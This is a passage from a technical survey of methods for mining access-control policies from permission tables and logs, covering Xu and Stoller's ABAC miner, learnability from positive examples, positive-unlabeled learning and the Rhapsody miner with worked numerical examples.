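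A legitimate but unusual permission causes the opposite problem. Suppose one of the 20 clerks files the company's annual tax return and is the only one allowed to. In the table, this permission looks exactly like the single leftover right to approve payments, so SVD gives it the same value, 0.05, and removes it.

The comparison is even less favorable in a log. Suppose a one-year log has 100,000 entries. If the clerk files the tax return once, that permission has a relative frequency of 0.00001. If the 15 clerks each wrongly approve one payment a week, they produce 780 entries, a relative frequency of 0.0078. Leaving out the wrongful permissions would therefore be penalized 780 times as heavily as leaving out the right to file the return.

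Permissions like the tax clerk's are common. In one real organization that Molloy studied, with more than 3,000 users and as many permissions, 409 permissions were each held by only one person, and more than 1,200 were each held by fewer than five. He reports that professional role designers speak of an 80–20 rule, under which roles should cover about 80% of assignments and the rest may be exceptions. In his view, an exception differs from an error only in that the administrator intended it. Frank and colleagues likewise say that no role miner can distinguish the two without further information.

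Personnel data supplies some of that information. When Molloy added each user's department to the real organization's data, prediction errors fell by about 25%. Attributes can also mislead. Last names seemed to explain permissions best, but only because most people had a unique last name, and adding them reduced prediction errors by just 8.5%. A department attribute would not expose the 15 clerks' shared mistake either. If they all work in accounts, it would make the mistake look even more like a rule.

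A filter can therefore identify permissions that are unusual for the people who hold them, and suggest ones that a person lacks but their colleagues all have. Frank and colleagues recommend giving an expert a list of exceptions, ranked by how likely they are, which is far less work than checking every cell. The leftover right to approve payments and the right to file the tax return would appear on that list, and a manager could quickly tell them apart. The 15 clerks' permission would not appear, so finding it takes someone who knows that clerks should not approve payments.

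## Xu and Stoller's method for mining attribute rules from logs

Xu and Stoller's method, first published in 2014, turns a log into rules about kinds of users and resources. To their knowledge, it was the first algorithm for mining ABAC policies from logs. Its input is a log of permitted actions and a table of attributes for every user and resource.

A rule has four parts: conditions on the user, conditions on the resource, a set of operations, and constraints that compare the user with the resource. One of Xu and Stoller's example rules lets users read and ask to work on any non-proprietary task in one of their projects that requires only expertise they have. Because the rule compares the user's projects with the task's project, it covers every project without having to list them.

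### From three log entries to one rule

Xu and Stoller illustrate the algorithm with a university where anyone who teaches a course may add and read scores in its gradebook. A professor and a student who works as a teaching assistant both teach the same computer science course. The log has three entries:

- The professor added a score.
- The professor read a score.
- The assistant added a score.

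The algorithm starts from a logged access that no rule covers yet, called the seed. Here the seed is the professor adding a score. The algorithm lists every way the professor's attributes match the gradebook's. The professor and the gradebook belong to the same department, and the professor teaches the gradebook's course.

It then builds two candidate rules from the seed. Rule A covers everyone who has added scores to this gradebook and matches it in the same ways as the professor, so it includes the assistant. Rule B covers only the professor, but includes everything the professor has done with the gradebook.

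At first, both rules list specific values, such as "department is computer science" and "courses taught include this one". A rule would name individual people only if their other attributes did not single them out. The algorithm then generalizes the rules by replacing specific values with comparisons, so "department is computer science" becomes "same department as the gradebook".

| | Users | Resource | Operations | Constraints |
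|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Faculty and students | Gradebooks | Add scores | Same department; user teaches the course |
| Rule B | Faculty | Gradebooks | Add and read scores | Same department; user teaches the course |

The two rules cover the whole log, so the algorithm next tries to merge them. The merged rule would let faculty and students add and read scores in gradebooks for courses they teach. The algorithm rejects this rule because it would let the assistant read scores, which neither original rule permits and which appears nowhere in the log.

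The algorithm then simplifies Rule B by removing "faculty" and "same department", which leaves a rule that anyone who teaches a course may add and read scores in its gradebook. This makes Rule A redundant, so the algorithm removes it. On a longer log, the algorithm would repeat merging and simplification until neither changed anything. It would then select rules in order of quality, skipping any that covered no new logged access, until the selected rules covered the whole log.

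The final rule is identical to the university's own and lets the assistant read scores, a grant that does not appear in the log. The algorithm rejected this grant when merging but accepted it when simplifying. The grant is right because the university intends it. Another university might let assistants enter scores but not see the rest of the gradebook. Its log could contain the same three entries, and the same rule would then include a wrong grant.

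The published pseudocode would not produce this rule. It removes a condition only if the shorter rule grants nothing outside the log, so "Faculty" would stay in Rule B and the assistant could not read scores. Xu and Stoller's earlier algorithm for permission tables required every rule to pass this check, because rules there may not grant permissions missing from the table. They write that they relaxed the requirement for logs, and the gradebook example is consistent with that, so the check in the pseudocode is probably left over from the earlier algorithm. Anyone who implements the method from the pseudocode alone will get a stricter miner than the one in the example.

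### How the algorithm scores policies and rules

Xu and Stoller give each policy a score, where lower is better:

score = size + wₒ × (unlogged grants ÷ number of users) + wᵤ × (combined frequency of the logged accesses left out)

Size is again weighted structural complexity, which here counts attribute values, operations and constraints instead of roles and links. Xu and Stoller favor small policies because usability studies found them easier to manage. The weight wₒ sets the penalty for unlogged grants, which is divided by the number of users so that the same weight works for organizations of different sizes. The weight wᵤ scales the frequency-based penalty for leaving out logged accesses. Unless noise detection is switched on, this penalty is zero because the algorithm adds rules until it has covered every logged access.

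Suppose the university has 20 users, only the professor and the assistant teach the course, wₒ is 22.5, and every element counts as 1 towards size. The final rule has size 4 because it contains one resource type, two operations and one constraint. Its single unlogged grant adds 22.5/20, or about 1.1, for a score of 5.1. A policy without that grant needs one rule for adding scores and a narrower one for reading them. Together they have size 7, so the shorter policy still has the better score.

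When the algorithm compares versions of a single rule, it uses a different score, where higher is better:

rule score = (logged accesses covered ÷ rule size) × (1 − wₒ′ × unlogged share of the rule's grants)

Rule B has size 6 and covers two logged accesses, so it scores 0.33. Without the "faculty" condition, it has size 5 and grants four accesses, three logged and one unlogged, so its score is 0.6 × (1 − wₒ′/4). If wₒ′ is 1, the score is 0.45, so the algorithm drops the condition and the assistant can read scores. If wₒ′ is 2.25, the score is 0.26 and the condition stays.

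### Why the right weight depends on an unknown

If a log contains nearly every permission that people hold, an unlogged grant is probably wrong and should cost a lot. If the log contains only half of them, many unlogged grants will be right, and a high penalty would block good rules. Xu and Stoller therefore set the weights from the log completeness c:

wₒ = 50c − 15, and wₒ′ = wₒ/10

This makes wₒ 35 for a complete log and 15 for one that is 60% complete. Below 30% completeness, the weight is negative, so the formula would reward unlogged grants.

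Xu and Stoller knew c because they generated their logs from known policies. A company that mines from a log because it has no permission table can't calculate c, since it doesn't know how many permissions it has granted. Xu and Stoller consider a rough estimate good enough. When the true completeness was 80%, estimates between 70% and 90% changed the accuracy of the mined policy by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is less reassuring for a company that can't tell whether its log is 40% or 90% complete.

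Even a correct estimate of the log's completeness does not guarantee the right rule. The gradebook log contains three of the four permissions the policy grants, so c is 0.75 and wₒ′ is 2.25. With these values and the size weights assumed above, the method keeps "faculty" and misses the university's rule. It would have found that rule with an incorrect estimate of 60%. A single grant has an unusually large effect in such a small example, but small groups of users are common in real policies too.

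### Tests on simulated logs

Xu and Stoller tested the method on four handwritten policies, for a university, a healthcare provider, project management and an online video service. The video policy has six rules and the others have about ten each. They also generated random policies with 20 rules. For each policy, they calculated how often each permission would appear in an infinitely long log, then drew permissions at those rates until the sample reached the completeness they wanted. In the larger tests, the most common rule was 25 times as likely to produce an entry as the rarest.

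Xu and Stoller compared each mined policy with the original in two ways. Semantic similarity is the Jaccard similarity of the permissions the two policies grant. Syntactic similarity measures how alike the written rules are by comparing each rule with its closest counterpart in the other policy and averaging the overlap in user conditions, resource conditions, operations and constraints.

Syntactic and semantic similarity can differ widely. Suppose users have four attributes, and a mined gradebook rule is correct except that it applies only to faculty. The user conditions agree on three of the four attributes, and the other three components match fully, so the syntactic similarity is (0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.94. But the rule grants only two of the four intended permissions in the example, so the semantic similarity is 0.5. Xu and Stoller also calculate syntactic similarity in both directions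 and keep the higher value, so a mined policy that contains every original rule scores 1 even if it has a bad extra rule.

With complete logs, the algorithm recovered all four handwritten policies exactly. For the random policies, the mined versions had a semantic similarity of 0.99 to the originals and were 17% smaller, because the originals were unnecessarily complicated.

When the logs were 60% complete, semantic similarity averaged 0.95 across the four handwritten policies and the random ones. A policy that granted only what the log contained would have scored 0.60, so the mined rules granted most of the permissions missing from the log. Fewer than 3% of the mined grants were wrong. Wrong denials were more common than wrong grants, and Xu and Stoller consider wrong denials safer.

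Two other approaches did much worse. Progol, an established program for learning logical rules from examples, reached semantic similarities of only 0.37 to 0.93 on complete logs. An author-topic model, the technique that Molloy, Park and Chari had used to mine roles from logs, stayed below 0.6 at every level of log completeness. It tended to produce narrow rules for single projects or departments.

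How useful these results are in practice depends on how complete real logs are. Xu and Stoller regard log completeness below 90% as a severe stress test, but their evidence is indirect. Molloy, Park and Chari had mined roles from real logs and were satisfied with policies that added at most 0.52% to the logged permissions, which suggests that they thought their logs were almost complete. Nobody had measured the completeness of those logs, because the actual policy was unknown.

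The simulation also made the missing entries easier to fill in than they would be in a real office. If a simulated user is half as active as a colleague, that user is half as likely to use each permission the rule gives them both. Real people leave permissions unused for reasons connected with their work, and a miner could easily mistake the resulting pattern for a rule. Ana leaves the client list unused, for example, and a whole department may not use a year-end permission for eleven months.

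The simulated logs contained no misuse or leftover permissions, since every entry came from the policy the algorithm was supposed to recover. Xu and Stoller left tests with noisy logs for later. The experiments also did not include missing attributes or permissions that no attribute rule could describe.

### When no exact rule exists

*On the Feasibility of Attribute-Based Access Control Policy Mining*, by Chakraborty, Sandhu and Krishnan, examines converting existing access-control systems to ABAC. Conversion can fail no matter how good the miner is, because two users with identical attributes may hold different permissions. To check a permission table for this, one can group requests that have the same operation, user attributes and resource attributes. If any group contains both a grant and a refusal, no set of attribute rules can reproduce the table. Rules that compare the user's attributes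 with the resource's don't help, because the comparison gives the same result for every request in the group.

The office's enforced policy fails this check if department is the only user attribute. Ana and Ben both work in accounts, but only Ana can edit the ledger. Dev and Eva both work in sales, but only Eva can read the ledger. The intended policy passes. The administrator's two mistakes cause the two conflicts here, but a missing attribute can also cause a conflict. If one accounts clerk files the tax return and the personnel data doesn't record this duty, the clerk's legitimate permission produces the same kind of conflict.

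Xu and Stoller point out that user and resource IDs always make an exact policy possible, because one can write a separate rule for each permission that names the user and the resource. But the result is as hard to manage as the original table, so they allow IDs only when no exact policy is possible without them. If IDs are the only attributes, each rule amounts to a role. They use this connection to prove that finding the smallest attribute policy is NP-hard, like finding the smallest set of roles.

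A positive-only log never fails the check, because a missing entry doesn't mean that access was refused. As with the crude miner, a rule that lets Ana edit the ledger can also let Ben edit it, and a rule that lets Eva read it can also let Dev read it, without contradicting the log.

### Rules with exceptions

Xu and Stoller's rule language cannot express "not". A policy can make exceptions with either negated conditions or deny rules. A negated condition is part of the rule that grants access, as in "employees who are not on leave may use the portal". With a deny rule, one rule lets employees use the portal and a separate rule forbids it to anyone on leave. Iyer, Masoumzadeh and Narendran observe that the two approaches seem about equally expressive and that access-control models typically adopt one or the other.

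Iyer and Masoumzadeh chose to mine deny rules in 2018. The University at Albany's *Mining complex access control policies* describes their work as part of a project on mining permit and deny rules that can conflict. In *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs*, Karimi, Aldairi and colleagues (2020) criticize Iyer and Masoumzadeh's method for generating a huge number of rules. Karimi and colleagues mine negated conditions instead and leave deny rules for future work.

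Their program sorts permitted requests into clusters and derives one rule from each. An attribute value becomes a condition of the rule if it is much more common in the cluster than in the whole log, and its negation becomes a condition if it is much less common. Suppose 30% of all requests for patient records are for payment purposes, but only 2% of those in a cluster of nurses' requests are. With a threshold of 25 percentage points, this 28-point difference would produce a rule that lets nurses read records except for payment purposes. The rule would refuse the few payment requests in the cluster, which the system had allowed.

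The best thresholds in the experiments were between 20 and 30 percentage points, which is too high for the program to detect many ordinary exceptions. If only 3% of requests come from people on leave, that share can't fall by 20 points in any cluster, so the program will never add the condition "not on leave".

The program then uses its rules' errors on the log to improve them, loosening rules that refuse permitted requests and tightening rules that grant refused ones. Tightening requires logged refusals, which made up 91% of the data for the university policy. On a log of only permitted requests, this step could only loosen rules.

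Karimi and colleagues adapted three of Xu and Stoller's policies and added negative conditions to them. They then compared three miners on random samples containing 0.1% of the data. Rhapsody, a miner that Cotrini Jimenez and his colleagues designed for sparse logs, cannot express negation either.

| Policy with negative conditions | Karimi and colleagues | Rhapsody | Xu and Stoller |
|---|---|---|---|
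| University | F1 80%, 10 rules | F1 89%, 385 rules | F1 16%, 10 rules |
| Healthcare | F1 76%, 15 rules | F1 79%, 123 rules | F1 73%, 3 rules |
| Project management | F1 49%, 12 rules | F1 63%, 31 rules | no result after 24 hours |

Rhapsody was the most accurate on all three policies, although it could not express the exceptions. It listed the permitted cases one kind at a time, which took up to 38 times as many rules. In this test, negation made policies shorter and easier to read, but not more accurate. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that negative conditions do not always improve a policy. Xu and Stoller's method did far worse here than in their own tests, but a log with a thousandth of the data is far outside the range for which they chose their weights.

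### Missing attributes

Real personnel and resource data often has gaps. Xu and Stoller allow a value to be unknown, but a user whose department is unknown fails every condition that mentions departments and may therefore be wrongly denied access.

Karimi and colleagues replace each missing value with the label "UNK", which their program treats like any other value. If many people in a cluster have no recorded department, "department is UNK" can become a condition of the rule. New employees would then qualify for access because their department had not been recorded.

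Bui and Stoller (2020) used a three-valued logic, in which a condition on missing data counts as unknown rather than false. In *An Approach for Handling Missing Attribute Values in Attribute-Based Access Control Policy*, Bui, Shabram and Matricia (2025) object that this logic requires a more complicated policy language and doesn't help administrators complete their records. They instead try to infer the missing values from the permissions people hold.

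Their program groups similar users and resources, then uses linear regression to find the conditions that best predict access within these groups. In one example, a professor's file lists neither a department nor any courses taught. Other professors can change the gradebooks of courses they teach, and this professor can change the gradebook for an introductory computer science course, so the program infers that the professor teaches it. It doesn't infer a department, because none of the conditions it found important involves one.

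Bui and colleagues tested this on the university and project-management policies after deleting 3%, 6% or 9% of the attribute values. The program made no wrong predictions. It filled in about 85% of the missing values in the university data and 70% in the project-management data, and left the rest blank.

The permissions in this test came from the correct policy, which matters because the method assumes that people hold their permissions for good reasons. If a professor no longer teaches a course but can still change its gradebook, and the professor's list of courses taught is blank, the program would probably record the professor as the course's current teacher. A rule mined from the completed data would then treat the leftover permission as legitimate. The method also starts from a full table of permissions. A log would have no entry for a new teacher who had not yet opened the gradebook,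 so the program could not infer the course that way.

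## What can be learned from permitted actions alone

Xu and Stoller base their penalty for unlogged grants on an estimate of how complete the log is, which a company that has only the log cannot check. Other mining methods that use only a log of permitted actions have the same problem. Such a log is equally consistent with every policy that allows the logged actions, from one that allows nothing else to one that allows everything.

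### Gold and Angluin on learning from positive examples

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied this problem for languages, asking whether a learner who hears only correct sentences can work out which language in a known set they come from. In access-control terms, the learner reads log entries one at a time and names a policy after each. The log eventually includes every permitted request and never includes a forbidden one. The learner succeeds if it eventually names the right policy and never changes its answer after that.

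Suppose an archive receives a new document every day without end. A trainee may read either all documents or only those on some finite list, and any list is possible. No learner can identify every one of these policies from a log of what the trainee reads. Suppose the trainee reads document 1 over and over. The learner must eventually answer "only document 1", because that may be the policy. The trainee then reads documents 1 and 2 until the learner answers "only documents 1 and 2", and so on. Every document eventually appears in this log, so the right answer is "all documents", but the learner never settles on it because it keeps going back to finite lists.

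The task would be easy if the log recorded refusals and the trainee eventually tried every document. The learner could answer "all documents" until the first refusal, and after that list the documents the trainee had read so far.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which sets of policies a learner can tell apart from positive examples. Each policy must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of permitted requests that no narrower policy in the set also covers. A policy that allows all documents has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of documents there is a policy that allows only those. If the archive instead opens whole projects to the trainee, and there are finitely many projects, one document from each open project is a tell-tale, because any policy that covers those documents must open at least the same projects.

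A real office has a finite number of possible requests, so a full list of a policy's permissions can always serve as its tell-tale. The learner can succeed in Gold's sense by granting exactly the requests in the log. But it reaches the correct policy only after people have used every permission, and Ana may never use her permission to open the client list.

### The tightest policy that fits

Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, set a more practical goal. His learner also sees only positive examples. It may wrongly deny a small share of permitted actions, but it must never grant a forbidden one. Natarajan called this learning with one-sided error.

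Suppose a company has offices in France, the US and Japan, and each office employs engineers, secretaries and auditors. The log for the travel-booking system contains two users, a French engineer and a US secretary. A rule can require a country, a job, both or neither. Because the two users share neither country nor job, the only single rule that covers both has no conditions and admits all nine combinations of country and job. If both had been engineers, the tightest rule would have admitted only engineers.

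A policy with several rules can fit the same log much more closely:

| Policy | Kinds of employee admitted |
|---|---|
| French engineers; US secretaries | 2 of 9 |
| All engineers; everyone in the US | 5 of 9 |
| All engineers; all secretaries | 6 of 9 |
| Everyone in France; everyone in the US | 6 of 9 |
| Everyone | 9 of 9 |

The tightest of these policies admits only the two kinds of employee in the log. With enough rules, a policy can admit those two and any combination of the other seven, so 2⁷, or 128, policies fit the log. Xu and Stoller's language allows a condition to list several values, so its tightest single rule requires the country to be France or the US and the job to be engineer or secretary, which admits four kinds. The same two log entries can therefore lead to a policy that admits two, four or nine kinds, depending on how the miner's designer lets it write rules.

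Natarajan proved that learning with one-sided error is possible if and only if the set of possible policies meets two conditions. The set must not grow too fast as the descriptions of requests get longer, and it must be closed under intersection, which means that if two policies are in the set, so is the policy that grants only what both grant. Single rules meet the second condition, because combining the requirements of any two rules gives another single rule. The log therefore always has a single tightest rule, which cannot grant more than the true rule does.

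Policies limited to two simple rules do not meet this condition. Suppose the log contains engineers and secretaries from both France and the US. "Everyone in France; everyone in the US" fits, and so does "all engineers; all secretaries". The first policy also admits French auditors, and the second also admits Japanese engineers. Either grant could be wrong. The safe choice would be to admit only the four kinds of people that both policies admit, but that takes four rules. Natarajan's proof uses the same situation, in which all the examples come from the overlap of two policies and the overlap is not itself a possible policy, so the learner cannot safely choose either.

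For sets of policies that meet both conditions, Natarajan's algorithm outputs the tightest policy after reading this many log entries:

m = h × (d ln 2 + ln h)

Here 2ᵈ is the number of possible policies. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the resulting policy wrongly denies at most a share 1/h of future permitted requests. A policy that would deny more than that share fits m random entries with probability at most (1 − 1/h)ᵐ. There are at most 2ᵈ such policies, so the probability that any of them fits is at most 2ᵈ(1 − 1/h)ᵐ, which is no more than 1/h for this m.

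The company has 16 possible single rules, so d is 4. For an error of at most 10%, with 90% confidence, h is 10 and the formula gives 51 entries. If employees had ten attributes with three possible values each, learning a single rule would take 162 entries. If a policy could have any number of rules, learning it would take about 409,000, because there would be 59,049 kinds of employee and a policy could admit any combination of them. Even with that many entries, the learner would admit only the kinds of employee that appeared in them.

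The guarantee assumes that the log contains no misuse and that the intended policy is in the chosen set. If the company wants to admit only French engineers and US secretaries, a learner restricted to single rules will wrongly admit the other seven kinds. Natarajan also weights errors by how often requests occur. A policy that locks out the clerk who files the annual tax return can easily meet the 10% limit, because the clerk makes that request only once a year.

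Some preference between policies must therefore come from outside the log. One way to supply it is to restrict the form of the rules. Xu and Stoller also penalize policies for granting permissions that don't appear in the log, while Rhapsody requires each rule to reach a minimum reliability.

### Estimating how many permissions went unused

Another approach is to estimate how often a permitted action fails to appear in the log. Elkan and Noto (2008) developed such a method for biology in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They maintained a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes and wanted to find others that belonged in it. Nobody keeps a list of proteins that don't belong, so every protein outside the database was unlabeled, just as unlogged requests are.

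Let x stand for the attributes of a request. Let y be 1 if the intended policy permits the request, and let s be 1 if the request appears in the log. An ordinary classifier can learn P(s = 1 | x), the probability that a request like x appears in the log. Assuming that the log contains only permitted requests, this probability is the product of two others:

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

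Elkan and Noto then assume that every permitted case has the same chance c of being recorded, whatever its attributes. The last factor becomes c, and dividing by it gives the correction:

P(y = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) / c

In access control, c is the log completeness that Xu and Stoller needed to know, as long as the enforced and intended policies agree. Elkan and Noto's methods for estimating it include averaging the classifier's scores over known positive cases and taking the highest score. They prefer the average because it depends less on any single case.

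The method worked well when its assumption held. Elkan and Noto generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, labeled a random 20% of the positive ones, and estimated that fraction, c, at 0.193 from 20 labeled validation points. Their methods also performed better than the best earlier one on the protein data, where they had already found by hand that 348 of 4,906 unlabeled records belonged in the database.

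People do not use their permissions at random, however. Suppose a company lets all 120 of its engineers and all 120 of its auditors read a server's error reports. Over a year, 72 engineers and 6 auditors do so, which is 60% of the engineers and 5% of the auditors. The highest score is 0.60, so the correction gives these results:

- Engineers: 0.60 / 0.60 = 100% permitted.
- Auditors: 0.05 / 0.60 = 8.3% permitted.

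Averaging the scores instead gives c = 0.56, which produces estimates of 9% for auditors and an impossible 108% for engineers. Using the log's true completeness, 78/240 or 32.5%, would not help much either, because it gives 15% for auditors and 185% for engineers.

A better estimate of a single c can't fix this, because another company could produce the same log. That company permits all 120 engineers but only 10 auditors, and 60% of the permitted people in each group use the permission. Its log also contains 72 engineers and 6 auditors. The correction is badly wrong for the first company even though it is right for this one.

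*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* describes the constant-rate assumption as very strong, along with another common assumption, that permitted and forbidden cases are cleanly separable. If job title alone determined permission and none of the six logged auditors' entries was misuse, all 120 auditors would be permitted. The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about the auditors. Separability holds for the first company, but it fails for the second if the ten permitted auditors have a special duty that the personnel data does not record.

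The paper proposes letting the chance of being recorded depend on some of the attributes. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) likewise argues that most data of this kind has selection bias, for instance because people label the more obvious positive cases. In the first company, a miner given the rate at which permitted auditors use the permission, 5%, would divide 0.05 by 0.05 and correctly get 100%. But it could not estimate that rate from the log without another assumption about who is permitted.

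### Evidence that would settle the question

A recorded refusal can distinguish the two companies. If an auditor asks for the error reports and the system refuses, the company does not admit all auditors. The absence of refusals is harder to interpret, because auditors who know they have no access, or have no use for the reports, will not ask for them. A refusal is also evidence only of the enforced policy, and it may be wrong, as Ben's was.

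Stated prohibitions help narrow down the intended policy. If the company with nine kinds of employee prohibits auditors from using the travel-booking system, that rules out three of the seven undecided kinds, and the number of policies that fit both the log and the prohibition falls from 128 to 16. But the prohibition doesn't determine which of the four kinds still undecided should have access.

A miner could also ask an administrator. Angluin (1987), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied several kinds of question a learner might ask. In a membership query, the learner asks about a single case, such as whether a Japanese engineer may use the system. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole policy and asks whether it is correct, and if it isn't, the answer includes a case the policy gets wrong. The learner can also ask whether everything the policy grants is intended (a subset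 query), which can expose wrong grants, or whether the policy covers everything intended (a superset query), which can expose wrong denials.

In the error-report example, one membership query would be almost enough to distinguish the two companies. The miner could pick an auditor who has not read the reports and ask whether that person is allowed to. In the first company, the answer is always yes. In the second, only 4 of the 114 auditors absent from the log are permitted, so the answer is yes about 3.5% of the time.

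Asking questions can also be far more efficient than reading log entries. If the intended policy is a single rule over ten attributes, the miner can start from one logged user and ask about ten hypothetical people, each differing from that user in one attribute. Each answer shows whether the rule has a condition on that attribute, so ten answers identify the rule exactly. If the policy can admit any combination of employees, the miner needs a separate answer for every kind of employee it has not seen. That takes seven questions for the nine kinds in the travel-booking example, but far too many when there are 59,049 kinds.

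In *Active Learning of Relationship-Based Access Control Policies*, Iyer and Masoumzadeh (2020) applied this idea to systems that grant access based on chains of relationships, for example to a nurse who works for the doctor treating a patient. Their program adapts Angluin's L* algorithm. It sends access requests to a running system, builds a model of the policy from the answers, and then looks for requests that the model gets wrong. They describe the program more fully in *Learning Relationship-Based Access Control Policies from Black-Box Systems* (2022).

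The program has to choose its requests carefully, because a single request can match several possible rules. In Iyer and Masoumzadeh's example of a medical records system, Daniel is a nurse who works for both Carol and Eve. Eve is treating Bob, and Carol is Bob's nurse. If the system lets Daniel open Bob's record, the reason could be that he works for Bob's doctor or for Bob's nurse. Carol is also treating Fred, and Daniel's only connection to Fred is that he works for Fred's doctor. A request from Daniel for Fred's record therefore tests the first explanation on its own.

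Iyer and colleagues later showed that a similar approach was feasible on two real web applications. The program first had to work out from the applications' web traffic which data objects existed and what attributes they had.

The program gets its answers from the running system, so it learns the policy the system enforces, including its mistakes. Only someone who knows the intended policy could correct those mistakes. The office's owner can easily say whether Ben should be able to edit the ledger, but in a company with thousands of users, nobody could reliably answer an equivalence query about the whole policy.

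## Rhapsody and sparse logs at Amazon and ETH Zurich

In *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*, Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018) mined policies from real logs from Amazon and ETH Zurich. They call these logs sparse because fewer than one in ten possible requests had ever occurred. With such logs, some existing miners produced policies that granted too much and others produced policies that granted almost nothing new, so the researchers designed their own miner, Rhapsody. It accepts a rule only if every sizeable group of people under that rule has used the permission often enough.

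### The three logs

Both Amazon logs are public. One comes from a contest to predict the company's access decisions and covers two years of employees' requests. The other is in the machine learning repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The third log records students' access to a computer lab at ETH Zurich. Cotrini Jimenez, whose thesis includes the work on Rhapsody, gives these figures:

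| Log | Users | Permissions | Share of users who had requested a given permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, contest | over 12,000 | over 7,000 | under 7% |
| Amazon, UCI | over 36,000 | over 27,000 | under 10% |
| ETH Zurich | over 50,000 | access to the lab | under 1% |

Refusals made up less than 5% of the requests in each log, although the thesis's introduction gives a looser figure of about 10%. Cotrini Jimenez attributes these refusals mostly to human error. People generally request what they know they can access, so a log contains little information about what an intruder might try.

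The contest log describes employees by their attributes but identifies each resource only by a number. Each rule can therefore cover only one resource, so Cotrini and colleagues could mine each resource separately, as they also did with the UCI log. They used only the most requested resources, four or five from the contest log and seven or eight from the UCI log (the thesis gives both counts for each log). Most of Amazon's other resources must have had even fewer logged requests. Because resources were mined separately, the tests did not involve rules that compare a user with a resource, such as "same department".

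### Why "all French users" is a bad rule

Cotrini Jimenez explains the method with a company of 48 employees and a single permission. The group sizes below follow from his figures.

| Group | Employees | Have used the permission |
|---|---|---|
| French engineers | 4 | 4 |
| French managers | 4 | 4 |
| French secretaries | 4 | 4 |
| French technicians | 4 | 0 |
| US engineers | 8 | 4 |
| Other US staff | 24 | 0 |

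The company wants engineers, secretaries and French managers to have the permission. Its system instead grants it to everyone in France and to four US engineers whom the administrator added by name after they complained. The French technicians have a permission they shouldn't have, but none of them has ever used it. The log also records some refused requests, all from US staff who aren't engineers.

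Many miners judge a rule by its confidence, which here means the share of the requests it would grant that the log shows as granted:

confidence = logged accesses under the rule ÷ all possible requests under the rule

"All French users" has a confidence of 12/16, or 0.75, and "all engineers" has 8/12, or 0.67. A miner that ranks rules by confidence will therefore choose the French rule, even though nothing in the log suggests that the four French technicians should have access. The rule's confidence is high because the other 12 French employees have all used the permission. Cotrini Jimenez shows that several other standard measures rank the two rules in the same order, because they depend only on the rule's confidence, its size and the totals for the whole log. Two established miners, APRIORI-SD and APRIORI-C, accept the French rule even if the log shows that the system refused all four technicians.

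Rhapsody looks at the worst subgroup instead of the average. One obtains a subgroup by adding conditions to the rule, and the rule's reliability is the lowest confidence found in the rule itself or any subgroup with at least T possible requests:

reliability = minimum of confidence(s), over all subgroups s with at least T requests

With T set to 4, the two rules score as follows:

- All French users: min(0.75, 1, 1, 1, 0) = 0.0
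- All engineers: min(0.67, 1, 0.5) = 0.5

The French rule fails because of the technicians it covers. The lowest value for engineers comes from the US, where half of them have used the permission.

The limit T keeps very small groups from determining whether a rule is accepted. A company with thousands of users nearly always has two who share some combination of attributes and have never used a given permission. If such pairs counted, almost every rule would be rejected. The administrator also chooses K, the lowest acceptable reliability. Cotrini Jimenez found that T worked well at about 1% of all possible requests, and K at about the share of all possible requests that the log shows as granted. For the small company, he uses a T of 4 and a K of 0.3.

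On a very sparse log, this value of K is easy to meet. Suppose 7% of 12,000 employees have used a resource. Then T is 120 and K is 0.07, so a group of 120 people passes if nine of them have used it, and the other 111 get access too. Cotrini Jimenez calls a rule overly permissive only if it has a sizeable subgroup below K, so the claim that Rhapsody never mines overly permissive rules means only that its rules have no such subgroup. Most of the permissions that an accepted rule grants may still be missing from the log.

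Using the threshold also means assuming that every sizeable permitted group uses the permission at some minimum rate. This is weaker than Elkan and Noto's constant-rate assumption but can still be false. In the earlier example, 60% of engineers and 5% of auditors had read the server's error reports, which would put K at about 0.33. Rhapsody would exclude the auditors, which would be correct if only ten of them had permission but wrong if all 120 did.

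### How Rhapsody finds its rules

The algorithm has three stages:

1. It lists every combination of conditions that covers at least T possible requests, and counts how many of those requests the log shows as granted. For this it uses APRIORI, a standard method for finding frequent combinations in large datasets. Adding a condition can never make a rule cover more requests, so once a combination falls below T, the search can skip everything built on it.
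2. It compares the rules in pairs. If one rule is a narrower version of another and has a confidence below K, the broader rule goes. Any rule that would grant a request the log shows as refused goes as well.
3. It looks for rules that cover exactly the same requests and keeps the shortest.

In the small company, five rules remain: engineers, French engineers, US engineers, French managers and French secretaries. An optional last step drops redundant rules, leaving engineers, French managers and French secretaries. This policy correctly gives the permission to 20 people, the 16 who have used it and the four US engineers who haven't. It also takes the permission away from the French technicians, but it leaves out the US secretaries, whom the company wants to let in.

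Cotrini Jimenez proves that Rhapsody outputs a rule if and only if the rule meets four requirements. It must cover at least T possible requests, grant no request that the log shows as refused, have a reliability of at least K, and have no shorter equivalent that is also reliable. Many other miners aren't guaranteed to find every such rule. CN2, an older rule learner, builds each rule by adding whichever condition looks best at that step, so it can miss a good rule whose conditions look unpromising individually. Rhapsody's guarantee does not extend to whether the rules match the intended policy.

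Rhapsody's preference for short rules can change who gets access later. In one of the thesis's examples, a rule admits all Italian programmers, and all the programmers happen to be Italian. Rhapsody would shorten the rule to "all programmers", which is easier to read and admits the same people today. But when the company hires its first Spanish programmer, only the shorter rule would admit them.

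Rhapsody's guarantee of brevity also applies to individual rules rather than the whole policy, and its policies were by far the longest in Karimi and colleagues' comparison.

Rhapsody's thorough search is slow because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so it cannot handle data with many attributes. Cotrini Jimenez considers this acceptable because access-control data usually has fewer than 20 attributes, and Amazon's has fewer than 15. Rhapsody processed every dataset in the experiments within 24 hours, which is tolerable for a job a company runs only occasionally.

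### Why ordinary cross-validation approves broad rules

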